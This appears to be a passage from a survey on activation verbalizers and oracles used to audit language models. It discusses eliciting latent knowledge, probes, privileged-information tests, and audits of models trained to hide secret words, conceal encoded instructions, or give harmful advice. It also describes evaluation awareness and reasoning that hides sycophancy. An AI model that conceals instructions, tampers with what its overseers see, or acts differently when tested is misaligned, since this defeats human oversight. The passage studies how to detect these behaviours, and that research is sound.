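The gist and the details of a description also need separate scores, because a combined score would not show that a verbalizer had the right topic but the wrong names. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstructed text. They score gist and details separately. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the strongest alternative, but at most 9.3 points more of the details.

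Some apparent contradictions disappear when the claims are stated in full. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles gave the answers "leaf" and "moon", which don't conflict because the model had two secret words.

### True of the input, the activation or the process

Denamganaï distinguishes three things a claim can be true of. A reader can check a claim about the input, such as "the user asks about trademarks", by reading the text. A claim about the activation concerns what the vector encodes. A claim about the process concerns the model's whole run over the text, and includes claims that attribute plans, beliefs or intentions to the model.

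A description can be wrong about the input and still be right about the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount a case from Anthropic's work on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt pointed to this. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses. "The user is Russian" may well have correctly described what the model represented, while a second description that called the user an English speaker could have been correct about the text.

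A description can also mention a detail that is true of the text but missing from the activation, because an activation doesn't have to retain every detail of its input. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* includes tests on stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates, so the true content of every activation is known. Whether an activation can hold a given detail depends on where in the text the researchers read it, since a detail from earlier in the text may have faded by that point.

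Denamganaï defines the claims that an activation settles as

$$A_h(h) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : \pi' \text{ produces } h\}.$$

Here $\pi'$ is one run of a model, including its weights and input, and $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi')$ is everything true of that run. A claim is in $A_h(h)$ only if it holds for *every* run that would produce exactly this vector. If a text about Sejong and a text about Taejong produced the same vector, the activation would determine that the text is about a Korean king but not which one.

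The definition is hard to apply because different texts will rarely produce exactly the same vector. An activation might therefore determine many details that no verbalizer could extract. Denamganaï suggests using probes of increasing capacity to find content that the model's later layers could use but the verbalizer leaves out.

For oversight, the most valuable claims are those that can be confirmed or refuted from the activation but not from the input text. Researchers can check some of these claims in model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden fact, goal or belief. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles could recover secrets that had been trained into a model and did not appear in the conversation.

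Claims about the process are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their finding of evaluation awareness by comparing test conversations with real ones, making prompts more realistic, and altering activations directly. The NLA's descriptions changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that this doesn't make it a *belief* that the model is being tested. A state that encoded artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded the same way. So "the model believes it is being tested" and "the model has noticed benchmark formatting" could both fit all the evidence, but they imply different behavior in a realistic test.

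### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

We have no answer key for a model's internal states, which is an instance of an older problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere. The problem is how to train the AI to report it.

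The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and to train it on easy cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A *direct translator* converts the AI's own understanding of the situation into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

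The translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every training case, so training doesn't favor the translator. Their answers differ only when people can't detect the tampering, which is when the answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better in training because it reproduces those mistakes.

A verbalizer trained on known answers is in a similar position to the reporter. It could score well on Pan and colleagues' dataset either by translating the target model's state, or by recovering the target model's instruction and predicting what the model that wrote the answer key would write about it. The two strategies give different descriptions when the target model's state is not what an outside reader would expect.

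Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematical form. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the system itself considers most probable. The answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \ge \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D),$$

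where $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the system's own model of the world and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what it observes when it answers.

The standard for describing an activation is closer to honesty than to factual accuracy. If the target model mistakenly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a correct description has to report the mistake. A verbalizer that wrote "Canberra" would describe the activation incorrectly, even though Canberra is the capital.

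Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. They also prove that rewarding true answers can fail to produce an honest system, even if every answer in training is graded correctly. If the grader would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, and the training method doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems, training may produce a system that simulates the grader. Feedback based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system.

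The theorem shows what *may* happen, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out feedback based on a system's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source. Verbalizers are one such method, but researchers train them by scoring their outputs, so they have the same problem.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, but real models may divide it differently. If nothing inside a model corresponds well to "believing" or "planning", a claim about its beliefs or plans may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Denamganaï's rule that either a claim or its negation must be true doesn't help in such cases.

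Researchers could get around the problem by creating the internal state deliberately, so that they know what it is. Denamganaï proposes doing this by altering activations, giving the model a persona in instructions that are later hidden, or training model organisms. In each case, researchers would need separate evidence that the model ended up in the intended state. Denamganaï's experiments avoid the problem by testing only claims about the input.

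### Information that is present and information that is used

A description can be correct about what an activation contains and still be a bad explanation of what the model did. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information that is left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step. A probe can detect this information, and a verbalizer may report it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model chose the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer still identified the right one with 0.739 accuracy in one test condition, 37 times chance. Suppose the right answer is "blue" and the model is about to write "red". A description that mentions blue would be correct about what the activation contains, and one that mentions red would be correct about what the model is going to do.

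In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features that align with a truth probe overlap with the features that affect a model's answer. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

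Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. These results come from one probe and one model, but they suggest that much of what a probe reads has little influence on the model's answer.

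Information can also influence a model without being easy to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this and the reverse in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. So a model may be using information that a verbalizer doesn't mention.

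Probes can also be misleading about what an activation represents. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that actually detects which word the model is processing. Knowing the word is enough to guess that it is a noun, whether or not the model represents nouns as a category. A verbalizer could make the same inference and present the result as something found in the activation.

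### Does a model's computation have a single correct explanation?

There may be no single correct account of how a network computes its output, even for someone with complete access to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity. To test whether explanations are identifiable, they trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself.

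They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simpler logical steps. They also tried the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found both, in 159 placements. All 159 passed a causal test, in which changing an internal state changed the output as expected from the algorithm.

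The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more tasks, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. The problem may therefore be smaller in language models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks, than in toy networks.

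Nobody can list every explanation of a language model's behaviour, so the evidence for larger models is less direct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs that circuits are still not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Disabling neurons by setting them to zero also gave completely different results about which neurons mattered than disabling them by resampling their values. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that evidence for circuits does not hold under reasonable changes to the analysis.

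Sparse autoencoders don't provide a neutral standard for judging descriptions either. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), their features are only one of several possible ways to break down a model's activity. A verbalizer's description that conflicts with one sparse autoencoder's labels might match those of another.

None of these experiments tested verbalizers, and their results matter much more for some claims than for others. "The text names King Sejong" is true or false regardless of how many circuits a model has. But "the model compares the two dates and then picks the later one" explains a computation, and an incompatible explanation might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues had no principled way to choose between such explanations, even though they could see every number in their network. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is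 different, because there a correct answer exists but people can't see it.

In the paper's experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The paper discusses stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. It also considers a pragmatic view that accepts any explanation that lets people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

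On the pragmatic view, an auditor loses little by accepting two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation. But if only one description implies that the model will behave differently once it is no longer being tested, the auditor needs to know which is right and can use the differing predictions to find out.

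## Does the description come from the activation, the input text or the verbalizer's own knowledge?

Suppose a target model processes the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer that receives the activations writes that Aziz comes from Pakistan. The description may reflect the target model's own representation of Pakistan. Or the verbalizer may have recovered only the name from the activations and guessed the country from it, as a person reading the sentence might.

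Li and colleagues (September 2025, revised for ICML 2026) tried to find out which of these happens. They call information about a model privileged if inspecting the model's internals reveals it but prompting the model does not. They tested Patchscopes, which requires no training, and a verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' method, using Llama 3.1 and Ministral as target models.

### How well does a model do without the activations?

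The first test uses the same factual questions as the comparison of Llama and Ministral verbalizers above. In one, the target model reads a phrase about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline without activations, in which the same model answers from an ordinary prompt containing the phrase and the question. The scores below are averages over six kinds of question.

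| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary prompt, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Results varied by task. On Llama, the trained verbalizer did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Its lead on sports isn't good evidence of privileged information, because answers were limited to 20 tokens. A prompted chat model often needs more than that to reach its answer, while the verbalizer has learned to answer briefly. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the Llama average changed from 0.38 to 0.49.

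A high score on these questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer recovered anything about the target model beyond its input text. At most, the questions can test whether the activations have lost information about that text.

### Can a verbalizer recover the text and answer from that?

The prompted model had the original text, while a verbalizer has only activations, so the comparison is fair only if the activations contain enough of the text to answer from. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, on 8.8 million passages from a web search dataset to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15.

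Given the activations of all tokens, the inverter for Llama reproduced the test phrases almost word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences. Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. It tended to keep the structure of a phrase but get the names wrong, for example turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

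Li and colleagues then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model, which had no training on activations, and asked it the same questions. The table shows the results when the inverter had all the activations.

| Question | Trained verbalizer, layer 15 | Llama with the recovered text | Llama with the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
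| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

When both methods use a single layer, the verbalizer does better than inversion on athletes' positions and sports, according to the figures in Li and colleagues' paper, although the text says inversion always does better. On the other four questions, recovering the text and answering from it does at least as well as the verbalizer. Text inversion is therefore a confound, since the verbalizer could be getting its scores the same way and we can't tell from the scores whether it is.

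The ordinary Llama model got 44% of the currencies and 49% of the sports right, but only 5% of the constellations, when it answered from text that the best inverter had reconstructed from a single activation. Some of the correct answers probably came from incorrect text, since "basketball" is still the right answer if the inverter replaces one basketball player with another.

### What happens when the answer isn't in the text?

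A better test uses facts that the target model has learned but that a verbalizer can't get from the input or its own training. Li and colleagues built one, PersonaQA, around 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned target models on 500 generated biographies and interviews per person. The target model then reads only "My name is" and the name, and the verbalizer has to give one of the person's attributes.

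The dataset has three versions. In the original version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. In the shuffled version, the people swap attributes at random. In the fantasy version, both names and attributes are made-up words. The scores below are for the country, with Llama as the target model.

| Version | Example | Ordinary prompt | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
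| Original | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, the trained verbalizer was right twice as often as the prompted model, but this advantage disappeared when the attributes no longer fit the names. With Ministral, the gap on the original version was even wider (1.00 against 0.03) and disappeared in the same way. So a verbalizer can beat a text-only baseline without reporting what the target model has learned. The baseline was also weak, because the prompted model often gave long answers or refused to guess.

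Li and colleagues also scored the answers for the shuffled target model against the original attributes. The trained verbalizer named the stereotypical country for 94% of the people and the country the target model had learned for 3%. The pattern was similar for music genres (49% stereotypical, 6% learned) and board games (42% stereotypical, 1% learned).

They conclude that the verbalizer relies on its own knowledge of the world, which is the most natural reading of these numbers but not the only one. The target model started from the same Llama base model and had learned the same stereotypes before fine-tuning. Its activations at "Mohammad Aziz" may still have encoded Pakistan, and the verbalizer may have read this correctly. The newly learned country may also be stored in the target model's weights and appear in the activations only when the text requires it, which "My name is Mohammad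 Aziz" doesn't. Either way, an auditor who wanted to know what the target model had learned about this person would get the wrong answer.

The zeros on the fantasy version are hard to interpret. The target model had learned the facts, since it named the right country 86% of the time when prompted directly. But the verbalizer had never encountered words like "Veloria", so it would have had to spell out an unfamiliar word from the activations. It could fail at this even if it could read a familiar country from the same activations.

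### What if the verbalizer knows facts that the target model doesn't?

To give the verbalizer the vocabulary, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The target model had learned about all 200 people. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the verbalizer on texts about 160 of them, then trained it to read activations. The test used the other 40. They also trained a linear probe on the target model's activations for the same 160 people.

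A second experiment used the same verbalizer but replaced the target model with an ordinary Llama that had not learned about any of these people. A verbalizer that reported only what the target model knows should score zero, but the scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.50.

| Attribute | Trained verbalizer, target knows the facts | Trained verbalizer, target doesn't | Patchscopes, target knows the facts | Patchscopes, target doesn't | Probe, target knows the facts |
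|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Both methods did about as well whether or not the target model had learned anything about these people, so there is no sign that the correct answers came from the target model's knowledge.

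Li and colleagues take this to mean that the verbalizers state facts they have learned themselves, but guessing could also explain much of the result. A random guess among ten equally common answers is right 10% of the time, and if some answers are more common than others, favouring those does better. The test with the informed target model covers only 40 people, so a verbalizer with a true success rate of 25% could easily score between about 12% and 38% on one attribute.

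Patchscopes also has the advantage of 32 attempts at each answer, one per layer. With no information from the activation, it would score 0.30 by naming three different answers out of ten, and 0.50 by naming five. Li and colleagues tested this effect on the shuffled dataset by prompting an ordinary Llama 32 times without activations and counting an answer as correct if any of the 32 outputs was. It scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, not far below the 0.24 and 0.27 that Patchscopes reached with activations.

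The scores don't clearly reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge of individual people either. Before it learned to read activations, it gave the right attribute for 69% of its training questions on average, but it scored only 27% with the uninformed target model. It may mostly have learned the list of possible answers, which would also explain why the scores rose from zero. Giving the verbalizer activations from the wrong person would directly measure how often it guesses correctly.

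The probe did no better than the trained verbalizer. Perhaps the activations contained little about these people, or 160 examples were too few to train a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers. There was little information about countries to find in any case, because the target model named the right country only 20% of the time when prompted.

### How do gaps in the activation lead to disagreement?

If an activation doesn't determine a detail, or the verbalizer can't extract it, the verbalizer will usually write whatever its own training has made likely. A verbalizer that associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan will write "Pakistan", and one trained on his invented biography will write "France". Both descriptions are fluent, and a reader can't tell from either one that the detail came from the verbalizer.

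In another experiment, Li and colleagues used Patchscopes with two verbalizers on a target model that had learned the shuffled facts. An ordinary Llama gave the right attribute 2% to 3% of the time, depending on the layer, and a verbalizer that had also learned the shuffled facts gave it 19% to 35% of the time. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 16% to 32% of the questions, even though they received the same activations. The second verbalizer's extra correct answers could have come from the activations or from its own weights.

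The wording of the question can also affect the description. Li and colleagues gave the trained verbalizer activations from the phrase about New Zealand's coin, with a prompt stating that the currency must be the shekel, and its output agreed. When the prompt suggested the forint less firmly, the output corrected the suggestion and named the New Zealand dollar. They noticed that the verbalizer was more likely to reject a false suggestion about a well-known country than about a less familiar one, so its own knowledge also affects which suggestions it accepts.

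In one experiment in the study, the target model's own knowledge did appear in the verbalizer's answers. The target model read a list of attributes ending in "Their name is", and the verbalizer had to name the person. When the verbalizer had learned the original facts and the target model had learned the shuffled ones, the verbalizer got part of the name correct in up to 14% of cases in the last layers, but never the full name. However, the target model was already about to write the first name. The verbalizer was also a closely related model that received the activation at the same layer, so it only had to finish the target model's computation. Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens would do this more simply.

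### Can Activation Oracles report what a target model has learned?

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues replied to this criticism with their own version of the shuffled test, built with the original authors' guidance because the first dataset was not public. It has 100 people, again with 500 texts each. As in their other tests, the oracles had trained only on the original models' activations.

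On the three open models, an untrained verbalizer gave the right attribute about 5% of the time and the fully trained oracle about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%. By comparison, the trained verbalizer of Li and colleagues averaged about 4% across the six shuffled attributes with Llama. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

- The oracles had their usual broad mix of training tasks, while Li and colleagues used only Pan and colleagues' dataset.
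- The oracles for open models read activations from halfway through the target model. The earlier scores are averages over layers 1 to 15 of 32, and the early layers may not contain the facts yet.
- One of the open target models was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and none of the target models in the earlier study was larger than 8 billion.
- The newer study accepted alternative names for some answers, such as "hockey" for "ice hockey".

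The broader training probably mattered for at least one model. An oracle for Qwen3-8B trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions also did poorly, but improved a lot when Karvonen and colleagues added their other tasks. On Claude Haiku 3.5, however, all the training mixtures performed about equally well, so the 35% must have another cause. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have stored the facts differently, or that differences in how they trained its oracles may have helped.

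These scores should also be compared with the rate expected from guessing. Many attributes belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving one such answer for everyone would be right 3% to 5% of the time. The 14% score is clearly higher, but an oracle that favours popular answers might do better than 5% without reading anything about the person. Testing the oracle on activations from the original model, which had never learned about these people, would measure how often it guesses correctly. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the 35% score.

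It is also unclear what a perfect verbalizer would score. There were too few examples of each attribute to train a probe, and the target models' own accuracy depended on how the question was asked. They answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time, but yes-or-no questions about the same facts only about 55% of the time, close to chance. The oracles for Llama and Qwen outperformed the target models on the yes-or-no questions.

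The facts in PersonaQA aren't strictly privileged, because asking the target model open questions gets better answers than the oracle gives. The test can show that a verbalizer has conveyed information absent from the input, but not that it has found information prompting would miss. Showing the latter requires target models that don't disclose the information when asked, such as the secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues also tested.

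The reply weakens Li and colleagues' general claim that a verbalizer may need the same training data as the target model, because the oracles evidently recovered some of what the target models had learned without having seen it themselves. But the reply doesn't help much in judging a single description. Between 65% and 86% of the oracles' answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty and will often answer anyway.

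Li and colleagues propose testing the verbalizer on individual questions that it and the target model answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target model's answer once it receives the activations, the activations probably caused the change.

### Does separating reading from answering solve the problem?

The two-model method of Zhao and colleagues, which reconstructs the source text before answering, dates from September 2026 and responds to the same problem. They call it AVPO, short for Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization. An ordinary question-answering verbalizer produces its answer $a$ from the activation $h$ and the question $q$ in a single step, so nobody can see which part came from where. AVPO keeps the two steps apart:

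$$\hat{x} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h), \qquad a \sim p_{\text{QA}}(\cdot \mid \hat{x}, q).$$

The inverter $\pi$ writes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ without receiving the question. The second model, which Zhao and colleagues don't train further, doesn't receive the activation or the source. If an answer contains a name, a reader can check whether the reconstruction already contained it.

The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens from the last token's activation. It then writes eight candidate reconstructions of each training text, which receive the score

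$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

$G$ measures how well a model can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the gist, and $D$ does the same for a question about a detail. $A$ measures how much the proper nouns and numbers in the reconstruction overlap with those in the source. Further training makes high-scoring candidates more probable relative to low-scoring ones. This comparison was essential, because training on the high-scoring candidates alone barely helped.

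One inverter was based on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than its target, Llama 3.1. Four rounds of this training raised its combined gist and detail score from 0.389 to 0.624, while the best question-answering verbalizer scored 0.492. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The reconstructions also became repetitive, and in 37% of them at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

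Zhao and colleagues ran a test on unfamiliar material, using 250 one-sentence summaries of clinical notes and a different grader to judge meaning. They included a floor, the score of a model that answers without any text. The table gives the AVPO scores after four rounds, with Llama reading its own activations.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Correct main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
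| Three question-answering verbalizers | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| AVPO | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| No text (floor) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but it rarely found the correct name. Part of the improvement may come from letting the second model leave questions unanswered. On the main test, AVPO answered about 89% to 93% of the questions about Llama's activations, while the trained question-answering verbalizers answered almost all of them.

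On the patient's sex, AVPO scored no higher than the floor, which is the score of a model given no text. The activation clearly contained this information, because the other verbalizers recovered it almost perfectly, and so did AVPO's own inverter before the preference training (0.96). On the main complaint, AVPO scored well above the floor, so most of its correct answers must have come from the reconstruction.

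Separating the steps shows what the second model contributes, but the inverter is also a language model and can fill gaps from its own knowledge, just as a verbalizer does. In the earlier inversion experiment, "Emirates Stadium" would have appeared in the reconstructed text, and a second model would have treated it as information from the activation. Zhao and colleagues accept that a reconstruction may fail because the inverter is limited, rather than because the activation lacks the information.

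AVPO also doesn't resolve the objection about privileged information, because it trains the inverter to recover the input text. From a perfect reconstruction, an auditor would learn only the target model's input, which the auditor usually knows. For the target model that had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, a perfect inverter would return "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The second model, asked for his country, would probably output "Pakistan".

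## What do in-domain and out-of-domain tests each show?

An in-domain test gives a verbalizer activations and questions like the ones in its training data. An out-of-domain test changes at least one of four things.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The target model's weights | An oracle trained on the ordinary Qwen3-8B receives activations from a copy that has learned to keep a secret |
| The input text | A verbalizer trained on web pages receives activations from clinical notes |
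| The question | An oracle trained on questions about sentiment and personas has to name a secret word |
| The kind of vector | A verbalizer trained on single activations receives the difference between two |

A test can differ from training slightly or substantially. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets held out of training, covering subjects such as news topics and the language of a text. The texts and questions were new, but the target model was the same and the answers were still yes or no. When they audited fine-tuned models, the target model's weights and the questions both changed, and in one audit so did the kind of vector.

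### What does an in-domain pass establish?

Passing an in-domain test shows that the verbalizer has learned to produce correct answers on data like its training data. It doesn't show how, because the verbalizer can pass by relying on typical answers learned in training or on text recovered from the activation.

Researchers can measure how much of a verbalizer's score comes from typical answers by giving it no activation, or one from an unrelated text. Suppose a verbalizer scores 80% with the right activation and 72% with an unrelated one. The right activation adds only 8 points. An untrained model is a poor substitute for this baseline. The untrained models scored near chance on the classification datasets above, but Karvonen and colleagues suspect this was mostly due to the wording of their prompt.

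A verbalizer can also do very well at its training task without describing much. Denamganaï cites an early result from Chalnev, who used a method close to an NLA. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the training cycle worked, and gave little evidence about whether the descriptions were good.

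### Why is an out-of-domain failure ambiguous?

If a verbalizer fails on unfamiliar material, the activation may lack the information, or the verbalizer may be unable to extract information that is there. The verbalizer may also extract the information but leave it out of the answer, as the "leaf" oracle did with its own word.

A probe trained on the same activations helps separate these cases. If the probe detects the information in examples it wasn't trained on, the activation contains it and the verbalizer missed it. If the probe fails too, the information is more likely to be absent, though the probe may also have had too few training examples, or the information may be in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

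A successful probe can also mislead. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on activations from their Taboo copies of Qwen3-8B, and the probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. But the training and test data included activations from the same copies. Since each copy had one secret word, a probe could succeed by recognizing the copy, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge. A stricter test would train the probe on some copies and test it on others that hide the same words.

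They also looked for the secret word without a trained probe, by subtracting the ordinary model's average activation from the fine-tuned copy's and converting the difference into scores for every word in the vocabulary. The secret word ranked high when a copy was giving hints. For copies trained to refuse, it was sometimes hardly more prominent than in a shuffled baseline, particularly on unrelated requests. If an oracle fails in those cases, the reason may be that the activations contained little information about the word.

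Putting the two kinds of test together gives four combinations.

| In-domain | Out-of-domain | What one may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The verbalizer's skill extends to this particular change, provided that it beats a control with no activation or the wrong one |
| Pass | Fail | The verbalizer works on familiar material. The information may be absent from the new activations, or the verbalizer may be missing it, and a probe can help to tell which |
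| Fail | Pass | Something is probably wrong with one of the tests. The out-of-domain answers may be easy to guess, or the in-domain scoring may be too strict |
| Fail | Fail | There is no evidence that the verbalizer reads these activations, so its description should carry no weight. The layer or the injection strength may be wrong |

### Can Activation Oracles find hidden words and harmful training?

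The audits by Karvonen and colleagues are the main evidence that oracles work outside their training data. The audits covered three kinds of model that withhold information. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B played Taboo, each with a different secret word. Other copies of Gemma had learned whether their user was male or female, but had also learned to say they didn't know. A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt without revealing them.

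The prompts asked for the secret and the models gave harmless replies. The oracle received all the activations and one direct question. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, and found the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also identified the user's gender better than those methods did. Prompting the model to complete a sentence such as "The secret is" did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

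None of the secrets could be inferred from the prompt, so recovering the prompt can't explain these scores. But the scores depend on choices unrelated to the target model. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on a validation set. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions scored 91% at identifying the user's gender with its best learning rate and 65% with the next best.

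The way the secret was trained into the target model may matter even more. Bersia and Gaintseva's ordinary-model oracle named the word 94% of the time in the same game. Their copies of Qwen3-8B were fine-tuned only on Taboo, while 90% of the training data for the Gemma copies was ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues preferred mixed training because narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually easy-to-read traces. The two experiments also differ in base model and in where the activations came from. In one of Bersia and Gaintseva's conditions, the activations came from the copy's own hints, so an oracle could recover a hint and solve the riddle, but their oracle still did well when the copies wrote uninformative text instead. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which used Activation Oracles on many model organisms, likewise reports that an organism's interpretability depends strongly on how it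 was trained.

For the audit of harmful training, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the oracle the difference along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" They then used another model to infer the training topic from the oracle's answer.

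The guesses averaged 2 out of 5. The Activation Difference Lens, which combines Patchscopes with other techniques and needs tuning for each task, gave the same average. A 2 is better than it sounds because it meant that the guess named the right field, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that the model was misaligned. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow field, so there may have been no general misalignment to notice.

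### What happens when recovering the text doesn't help?

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, are much more pessimistic. They tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 on three tasks in which an oracle can't get the answer from nearby text. The oracles scored at or near chance on all three:

- The target model had an arithmetic problem and was about to answer. Asked for the answer, the oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
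- The target model had changed its answer to suit the user, and its written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
- The target model was working on a puzzle that lacked a key fact. The oracle couldn't say what the model was confused about.

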